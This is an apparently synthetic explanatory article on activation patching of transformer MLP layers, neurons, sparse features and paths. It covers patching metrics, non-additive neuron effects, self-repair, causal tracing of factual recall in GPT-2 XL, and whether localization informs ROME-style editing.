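# Patching transformer MLPs by layer, neuron, sparse feature and path

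## What is replaced when an MLP is patched?

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. It passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which acts on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream.

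Activation patching is a standard way to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. The researcher overwrites one internal value during a run, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and measures how much the output changes. In an MLP, that value could be the layer's whole output, one of its thousands of neurons, a direction involving many neurons, or only what the layer passes to one later component. These choices can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same MLP, mostly because of the layer's arithmetic.

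### Inside one layer

Let x be the vector that the MLP receives at one token position, after a normalisation step. A plain MLP computes

z = W_in x

a = φ(z)

m = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n + b

The matrix W_in maps x to a longer vector z, whose coordinates are the pre-activations. Most implementations also add a constant vector to z. The nonlinearity φ acts on each coordinate separately, and the results a_1 to a_n are the neurons. Each neuron scales a fixed output direction w_i. The output m is added to the residual stream. GPT-2 has this plain form, with a smooth nonlinearity named GELU. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did much of the early patching work on this model family in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

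Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated MLP. Here each neuron is a product of two terms:

a_i = φ(z_i) · u_i, with z = W_gate x and u = W_up x

The last step, the weighted sum of output directions, stays the same.

A researcher can intervene on the pre-activation z_i, the neuron's activation a_i or the MLP's output. In a plain MLP, patching z_i is equivalent to patching a_i, because z_i affects later computation only through a_i. In a gated MLP, the two interventions differ because patching z_i leaves u_i at its old value, and the neuron may take a value that it has on neither prompt.

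Changing one neuron's activation from a_i to a_i′, its value on the other prompt, moves the layer's output by (a_i′ − a_i) w_i, along the fixed direction w_i. Changing all n neurons this way makes the output the sum of a_i′ w_i plus b, which is the layer's output on the other prompt. Patching every neuron at a position is therefore the same intervention as patching the layer's output there. The changes from individual neurons add up exactly at the layer's output, but their effects on the model's final answer generally don't, because later layers are nonlinear.

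In the strict sense of "neuron", only the a_i are neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any single coordinate of a vector in the model, whether or not a nonlinearity comes just before it, so a coordinate of m also counts. But coordinate k of m is the sum over all i of a_i times the k-th entry of w_i, so overwriting it changes part of what every a_i contributes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the a_i from the coordinates of m by calling them "MLP activations" and "MLP outputs" respectively.

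### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". For an MLP layer it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the layer's output at the position of interest.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, up to the same layer and position.
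3. Overwrite the layer's output there with the saved one, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Read the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris", and subtract what the untouched Colosseum run gave.

Writing s for the output score, x for the prompt of the run and x′ for the prompt that supplies the replacement, the effect of patching a unit v is

effect(v) = s(x, with v set to its value on x′) − s(x)

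The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the landmark exposes the parts of the model that depend on the landmark, while everything the two prompts share (English, a statement about a location) stays the same. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would test where the model represents the language of the text.

The choice of score matters almost as much. A model's raw score for a token is its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, here logit(Rome) − logit(Paris), which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Every block adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to linear in that stream, so the same addition changes the difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other blocks have added. The log-probability of the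 right answer flattens out once that answer is already the top guess. Probability is even less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

The logit difference can also improve when a patch only disrupts the bad run. If the difference is +3 on the good prompt and −3 on the bad one, a patch that disrupts the bad run until the two cities' logits are equal brings the difference to 0. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) rescales the result so that the bad run counts as 0 and the good run as 1. On that scale, this patch scores 0.5. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately before concluding that a unit carries information about the answer.

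Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to test whether a unit is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to test whether the unit is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. If the circuit had two neurons that could each do the job alone,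 noising either one would not break the behaviour, but denoising either one would restore it.

A high denoising effect can be misleading, especially for late MLP layers. The restored activation carries everything the clean run computed upstream, so the effect can be high even if the layer only passes the answer along and does not compute it.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a unit's average value as a constant. Using the unit's mean over a reference set of prompts removes only what varies within that set. Using its value from one other prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. Effects can be compared across units only if the type of replacement is fixed, because a neuron's effect under zeros and a layer's effect under means differ in both the unit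 patched and the replacement used.

Even with a fixed source, patching a small unit such as a single neuron can create a combination of activations that no input produces, because the layer's other neurons keep their old values. A whole-layer patch mostly avoids this problem because it inserts a vector that the layer actually produced on another prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that the problem occurs in a simple case. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. A similar result holds for nearly every other shape, except a box aligned with the axes. An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but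 if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, the output may confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Whole-layer patches can also create unnatural combinations, because the inserted output is added to a residual stream that otherwise still comes from the prompt being patched.

### Three recurring tasks

Much of the evidence on MLPs comes from three narrow tasks, which researchers like because the right answer is clear and a matching corrupted prompt is easy to write.

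In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues score this by logit(Mary) − logit(John). Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted prompts keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats.

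In the subject-verb agreement task, the model must choose the verb form that matches the subject. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and the corrupted prompt changes the subject's number. Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb. "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", and "The athlete that the managers like" by "does", although the nearest noun is plural. Marks and colleagues ran these tasks on Pythia-70M, a very small model. Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs per version and 40 held-out pairs for evaluation.

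*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The score is the total probability of the endings above 32 minus the total probability of the rest, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so a component that normally promotes years after the start year now promotes almost every year, including those that are wrong for 1732.

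These scores are on different scales, so losing a tenth of a logit difference is not the same amount of damage as losing a tenth of a probability difference. The models also differ.

### How many units there are

GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. The IOI example above is 14 tokens long, and each unit is usually counted separately at each token position.

| Unit | What the patch overwrites | At one position | Over 14 tokens |
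|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | the output m | 12 | 168 |
| Neuron | one a_i | 36,864 | 516,096 |
| Path between two MLP layers | what one layer passes directly to one later layer | 66 | 924 |
| Path between two neurons | what one neuron passes directly to one neuron in a later layer | 622,854,144 | about 8.7 billion |

Two other units, sparse features and arbitrary directions, have no fixed count. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A patch can overwrite the weight of one feature. The number of features is a design choice, and Marks and colleagues trained 64 for each coordinate of the activation vector. A researcher can also patch along any direction in the space of neurons or outputs. There are infinitely many such directions, so the researcher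 needs a procedure for choosing one.

Each patch needs its own run of the model from the patched unit onward. This is trivial for layers, but patching neurons one at a time takes about half a million runs for a single pair of prompts. One pair is rarely enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 when they patched paths from attention heads. Patching neurons over 200 pairs would take about 103 million runs, even on a model that is tiny by current standards. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, when each neuron is counted separately at each token position. Most neuron-level work on large models therefore uses attribution patching, a gradient approximation that estimates every unit's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, with some loss of accuracy.

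### Scoring a set of units

A sweep tests units one at a time. Researchers then usually gather the units with the largest effects into a circuit, a small set that they claim produces the behaviour, and test the set as a whole. Let s(M) be the average score of the intact model, s(C) the score when every unit outside the circuit C takes its mean value, and s(∅) the score when all units do. Marks and colleagues define

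faithfulness(C) = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

and measure completeness by applying the same formula to everything except the circuit:

completeness(C) = (s(M without C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, contrary to the everyday sense of the word. If the intact model scores 3.0, the fully overwritten one 0.2, the circuit alone 2.44 and the model without the circuit 0.48, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out units that work against the right answer, a problem Heimersheim and Nanda regard as unsolved.

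Wang and colleagues had earlier used both names for somewhat different quantities. Their faithfulness is the plain difference between s(M) and s(C), which was 0.46 for their IOI circuit, or 13% of the model's 3.56. Their completeness is much more demanding, because it requires the circuit and the model to keep similar scores when the researcher removes any subset of the circuit from both. They had in mind a model with two duplicate mechanisms, where a circuit containing only one of them looks perfectly faithful. The later formula detects this case because the duplicate keeps working after the circuit is removed, but it tests only one subset, the entire circuit. The stricter test can reveal more incompleteness. For the IOI circuit, a greedy search over subsets found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original score.

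These formulas also depend on the replacement value, which the test writes into every unit it overwrites. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) divides a faithfulness test into six choices: the kind of component, whether the test cuts nodes or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether the test patches the circuit or its complement. It tabulates well-known circuit studies, including those on IOI and greater-than, and no two of them agree on all six. A faithfulness of 0.8 for a neuron circuit in one paper may therefore be barely comparable to 0.8 for a layer circuit in another.

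## Why do the effects of the parts not add up to the effect of the layer?

At the output of an MLP layer, the changes from single-neuron patches add up exactly, with neuron i contributing δ_i w_i, where δ_i = a_i′ − a_i. Neurons in the same layer don't take input from each other, so patching one doesn't change the others. If the effects on the final score don't add up, the cause must be in the later attention and MLP blocks, in the normalisation steps before those blocks and before the logits, or in the softmax when the score is a probability.

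### Interactions between pairs of neurons

Write F(m) for the output score as a function of the layer's output m, with everything upstream fixed and everything downstream recomputed. For a small change d in m,

F(m + d) − F(m) ≈ g·d + ½ d·H d

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to m, and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature), which measures how the gradient changes as m moves. Patching neuron i alone means d = δ_i w_i, so

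effect(i) ≈ δ_i g·w_i + ½ δ_i² w_i·H w_i

Patching the whole layer means that d is the sum of all the δ_i w_i. Subtracting the single effects from the layer's effect leaves

effect(layer) − Σ effect(i) ≈ Σ δ_i δ_j w_i·H w_j, summed once over each pair i < j

When we subtract the sum of the single-neuron effects from the layer's effect, the gradient terms cancel because they are linear. Each neuron's own curvature term also cancels, since patching that neuron alone already includes it. Only the interactions between pairs of neurons remain, and patching a single neuron can't reveal them.

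*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that patching any components jointly adds cross terms of this kind. These terms change any score for a set of components, but not a ranking of components patched one at a time. The compute needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and so about 4.7 million pairs. If the average interaction were 1/1,500 the size of the average single effect, and all the signs agreed, the pairs together would contribute about as much as the individual neurons. In practice the signs probably vary a good deal, which would cancel much of the pairs' contribution.

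Some evidence suggests that H is not negligible. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the score along single-neuron patches with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). These results show that the downstream network is far from linear, but not how large the interactions are, because they cover only each neuron's own curvature and not the cross terms.

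The expansion is also reliable only near the starting point. A whole-layer patch usually moves m much further than a single-neuron patch, and if the score has a threshold along the way, the curvature at the starting point may not reflect it.

### Two neurons, three outcomes

Take a layer with two neurons whose contributions add up to a number s. A patch sets a neuron's contribution to 0.

| Contributions | Score | Patch neuron 1 | Patch neuron 2 | Sum of the two effects | Patch both |
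|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | min(s, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 and +1 | max(s − 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| +3 and −3 | s | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, two neurons each add 1 to s, so s is 2 when both are present. If the score is min(s, 1), the neurons are redundant. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect. If the score is max(s − 1, 0), the neurons are jointly necessary. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing both does the same, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

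The effects of the +3 and −3 pair cancel. Unlike in the other two cases, they do add up to the layer's effect, which is 0. The mismatch appears when a researcher compares the sizes of the effects without their signs. Kramár and colleagues, for example, define a unit's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so each of these neurons scores 3 and the layer containing them scores 0.

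Both min(s, 1) and max(s − 1, 0) are linear except at a sharp corner. Their second derivative at s = 2 is zero, so the pairwise formula would predict no interaction for either. The formula works better for smooth scores. With the score −½(2 − s)², which levels off towards s = 2, removing one neuron lowers the score by ½ and removing both lowers it by 2. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is −1, which equals the product of the two changes (−1 and −1) and the curvature (−1). With ½s², which gets steeper, the single effects are −1.5 each and the joint effect is −2, a gap of +1. So two neurons that push the score the same way are redundant if the score levels off and jointly necessary if it steepens.

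Switching from noising to denoising swaps the two patterns. If both neurons start at 0 and the patch restores one or both, restoring either neuron alone has an effect of +1 for min(s, 1) and 0 for max(s − 1, 0). Restoring both has an effect of +1 for either function.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this asymmetry to classify connections. They call redundancy an OR gate, joint necessity an AND gate and addition an ADDER gate, then search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and those in both belong to ADDER gates. These definitions treat each unit as on or off, but neurons have graded effects, so the classification depends on the cut-off the researcher sets for each circuit.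 Chen and colleagues warn that mismatched cut-offs misclassify additive connections as AND or OR.

### Self-repair

Trained models contain a less tidy kind of redundancy called self-repair. When a researcher removes one component, later components often change their outputs in a way that makes up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues observed it in the IOI circuit, where removing an attention head that copies the correct name causes backup heads to copy it instead.

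McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair layer by layer in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The score was the logit of the model's own top answer, relative to the average logit. For each attention layer and each MLP layer they compared two quantities at the last token:

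- The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to that logit, with all later layers held at their original values.
- The total effect is the result of an ordinary patch, in which later layers recompute. The replacement values came from 15 other prompts, and McGrath and colleagues averaged the resulting effects.

On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also damage the later layers that depend on it.

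To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, which the researchers call erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the removal.

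The total compensation is the sum of all these downstream changes. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the removed attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. At the middle layers, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers. The model was trained without dropout (the random switching-off of units), so dropout can't explain why it learned to tolerate missing parts.

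The 92% and 70% figures come from removing attention layers, so they mainly describe how MLPs compensate for the loss of other parts. There is less evidence about removing neurons. Kramár and colleagues report the ratio of direct to total effect for MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, but only on a single pair of prompts about cities. Two of the neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which implies that the rest of the network offset most of their direct effect. But among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77, so the total effect was typically larger than the direct effect.

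### What does the repairing

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurement to individual attention heads and to ordinary pretraining text. It also found self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of it turned out to need no later layer at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so everything left in it gets scaled up. If S is the factor before the patch and S′ the factor after it, the change in the correct logit is

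Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Suppose that the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51, but the 2% rescaling of the original logit adds back 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as a rough indication because the fractions are so noisy. Rescaling also creates interactions between neurons in an MLP layer. The length of a sum of vectors depends on the angles between them, so two neurons that write in similar directions interact through the normalisation even if no later block reads either neuron's output.

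Another part of the gap comes from a few erasing neurons in later MLP layers. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, which repairs 0.7 of the loss, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repairing neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

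This kind of erasure also happens when nothing is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring transformer layers (attention and MLP together) add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The MLP blocks appear to do most of the reversing. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction, as if replacing it. They caution that deletion puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this last result may have a separate cause. GPT-2 showed no such reversal between layers, although it does have the IOI backup heads. Much of the older patching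 work uses GPT-2, so its estimates of how much a layer's effect shrinks downstream may not carry over to newer models.

### Which effects self-repair makes non-additive

Self-repair can explain why neuron effects don't sum to the layer's effect only if the repair is not proportional to the loss. Suppose two neurons in a layer each add 0.5 to a logit, and a later backup component always restores 70% of whatever is lost. Removing one neuron lowers the logit by 0.15 and removing both lowers it by 0.30, so the effects still add up. If the backup instead restores losses in full, but only up to 0.5, removing either neuron alone leaves the logit unchanged and removing both lowers it by 0.5. This is redundancy, where the individual effects sum to less than the joint effect.

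The available evidence suggests that repair is proportional to the change being repaired, at least for moderate changes. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as approximately linear. Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output between zero and twice its normal size, and found that the cosine similarity between that layer's output and the next layer's changed almost linearly. Beyond that range, the correction weakened. Neither study directly tested neurons within one MLP.

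Effects in different layers don't add up even when repair is perfectly proportional. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit, and its backup adds 0 while the component is present and 0.7 once it is gone. Patching the component to 0 lowers the logit by 0.3 and patching the backup to 0 changes nothing, but patching both lowers the logit by 1 because the joint patch overwrites the backup's response. Patching a window of neighbouring layers also overwrites the responses of backups inside it, so it can have a much larger effect than patching those layers separately.

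### Estimating single effects from random joint patches

Patching half a million neurons one at a time takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues describe a method called subsampling, which uses every run to estimate the effect of every unit. In each run, the researcher patches a random set of units, including each unit independently with probability p. The estimated effect of unit n is the average effect of the sets that contain n minus the average effect of the sets that don't. The same runs can also be used to check whether a faster method has missed important units.

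The method assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of the effects of patching its members alone. To see what happens when this fails, Kramár and colleagues add a fixed interaction σ for each pair of units and prove that

expected estimate for n = effect(n) + p · (sum of σ between n and every other unit)

The redundant pair from the table has σ = −1, since its joint effect is −1 and its single effects are 0. With p = ½, the estimate for each neuron is −½ instead of 0. The jointly necessary pair has σ = +1, and its estimate is −1 + ½ = −½, so the estimates don't distinguish the two pairs at this value of p. The cancelling pair has σ = 0, and subsampling recovers its single effects of −3 and +3.

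A small p reduces the bias, but then few sets contain any given unit and the researcher needs more runs. The bias disappears if a unit's interactions sum to zero. It is largest for a unit that has many interactions of the same sign, such as a neuron that, along with dozens of others, pushes up a score that levels off gradually. A biased estimate measures the average effect of patching n when a random fraction p of the other units is already patched, not the single-patch effect.

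The pairwise model does not capture redundancy among more than two units. If any one of ten neurons is enough for the full score, only removing all ten lowers it, so every pair has σ = 0. With p = ½, for any one neuron, the other nine are all in the patched set once in 512 runs on average, so the estimate for each neuron is about −0.002. Subsampling would miss all ten, as would patching them one by one.

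### Searching from layers down to neurons

A layer's effect is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effects of its neurons. Under cancellation, the layer has an effect of 0 while its neurons have effects of −3 and +3, and under redundancy, the layer has an effect of −1 while its neurons each have an effect of 0. Researchers usually patch large units first and then move to smaller ones, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend as a rule of thumb. This saves many runs, but a researcher who only looks inside layers with large effects will miss a layer whose neurons cancel.

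Kramár and colleagues also tested a search that patches groups of units and then examines the members of the groups with the largest joint effects. This search has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. It assigns units to groups at random, so two particular neurons that cancel will seldom land in the same small group, whereas patching a whole MLP layer always patches all its neurons together.

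If a researcher patches neuron 1, then neurons 1 and 2, and so on until the whole layer is patched, the successive changes in the score do sum exactly to the layer's effect, however nonlinear the downstream network is. A layer with a nonzero effect must therefore contain at least one neuron that changes the score when it is patched after certain others. For the redundant pair, patching the first neuron changes the score by 0 and then patching the second changes it by −1, whichever neuron goes first.

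## What does patching whole MLP layers show?

The best-known layer-level result is about factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network do this, and they based a method for editing facts on that conclusion. The evidence depends a good deal on how they grouped the layers and corrupted the prompts.

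### Restoring facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly. They corrupted each one by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (e.g. "The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored clean activations in one place at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. They call this procedure causal tracing. It is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt.

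Restoring the residual stream works at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. It also worked at the last token of the subject, where restoring the clean stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To separate the MLPs from attention, Meng and colleagues tried restoring single MLP outputs, but the effects were generally negligible, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers (around layer 17) recovered 6.6 points, while attention recovered only 1.6. Attention had larger effects at the last token of the prompt.

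These averages hide a lot of variation between facts. The best fixed location for an MLP window raised the probability to 15.0%, but choosing the best window for each prompt raised it to 23.6%, close to the clean run's 27.0%. Some of that gap probably comes from picking the maximum of many noisy numbers, but the effect does peak elsewhere for some facts. For example, the important token for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

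In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer, as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later layer worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. So clean information about the subject has to go through the middle MLPs before it can help with the answer, and by the later layers those MLPs have already contributed. This is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the 6.6 points, although the frozen MLPs also keep writing corrupted information into the stream, which could itself interfere with the answer.

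### Windows and single layers

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original experiment, the peak effect of restoring a window was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other scores and types of corruption, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum. Restoring single layers also produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

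They suggest two reasons. Restoring neighbouring layers together keeps corrupted information from flowing back in between them, and the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone. Measuring the effect as a probability can also produce an excess by itself. Suppose the answer's probability starts at 8.5% and restoring each of five layers adds 0.2 to its log-odds. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, so the five separate gains sum to 8.5 points. Restoring all five together adds 1.0 to the log-odds and raises the probability by 11.7 points, which is 1.38 times that sum, even though the layers don't interact before the softmax. Using probability can't explain all of the excess, since it also tends to appear with logit differences.

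Wide windows also make it harder to tell which layer matters. A ten-layer window around layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and if only one layer mattered, every window containing it would show the effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

The type of corruption makes an even larger difference. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts to replace the subject with a similar one (the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum) instead of adding noise. Depending on the window size, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, and with swaps the bump around layer 16 was barely visible. One likely reason is that two landmarks have a lot in common, so a swap removes less information than noise does. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. On the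 IOI task, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. Noise splits their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas a swap shifts it to the other name. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, however, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise.

Even the special role of the last subject token depends partly on the score. With swapped subjects, the MLP effects at that token summed to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference.

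### The first MLP of GPT-2

Plots of MLP effects in GPT-2 usually have another peak at the first few layers. Zhang and Nanda set it aside because the first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. Wang and colleagues found the same strong effect on IOI in GPT-2 small, where knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. None of the other eleven MLPs mattered much individually, but knocking out all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about as much as knocking out the first one did. So MLPs with small individual effects may still matter together, and an explanation of the task shouldn't leave them out on the basis of single-layer results.

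*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the first MLP in GPT-2 small is still the only one with a notable effect after fine-tuning on IOI or on corrupted versions of the task.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, reads this layer as an extension of the token embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so a token's raw encoding tends to raise the logit of that same token, which is rarely the right prediction. As far as Nanda can tell, the first MLP re-encodes each token to get around this, and later layers read its output where they would otherwise read the embedding. Overwriting the layer would then be much like deleting the word, which harms almost any task. (The gradient approximation to patching also does badly on this layer.)

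A large patch effect doesn't distinguish an embedding from a computation specific to the task. But an embedding depends only on the token at that position, while most task computations need context, which suggests a test:

1. Compute the layer's output for each token in isolation, with attention to other tokens blocked.
2. Insert these stored outputs into the task prompts in place of the real ones.
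3. Check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the layer is acting as a lookup table for tokens, at least on this task.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a related experiment on a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the scores of words that have already appeared and so has to detect them. The researchers defined a token's "effective embedding" as the first MLP's output when given only that token's embedding, and removed everything else from the head's input at the attended position. The head's attention to the token fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. When they instead used the residual stream from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and to the start of the text, the median fall was 0.06. So token identity accounts for much of what the head uses, but not all of it. The drop in attention isn't strong evidence against treating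 the first MLP's output as an embedding, because the layers between that MLP and the head also write to the residual stream.

Sequence continuation provides a contrast. For prompts such as "1 2 3", *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found two highly important MLPs in GPT-2 small, in layers 0 and 9 (counting from 0). The paper tentatively interprets the layer 0 MLP as a further embedding. To study layer 9, the researchers decoded the model's best guess from the residual stream after each layer. In 1,396 of 1,536 prompts that mixed a sequence with other words, the guess after layer 8 was a number already in the prompt, such as "3", and the guess after layer 9 was the next number, "4". Turning "3" into "4" is only right in a counting context, so layer 9 seems to be part of the task computation. This evidence came from decoding, since patching had shown only that both layers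 were important.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's output matrix as a memory in which the neurons' activations for a subject (the key) retrieve a vector of facts about it (the value). ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that, for example, the key for the Space Needle retrieves a vector that leads the model to output "Paris". The edits worked well, and they took this as evidence that middle MLPs store facts.

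Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. If restoration finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest restoration effects. For 652 facts that GPT-J knows, they restored windows of five MLP layers and ran ROME at nine layers. The correlation between restoration effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8%.

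Those percentages are less damning than they look, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, and restoration still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is close to what the restoration experiment does, but even then restoration added only about 3 points.

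Hase and colleagues think restoration shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can best alter the output. They therefore don't conclude that the restoration results are wrong. The two locations can differ because each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, we should expect edits to succeed at many layers, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was originally stored in the edited layer.

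### Measurements in newer models

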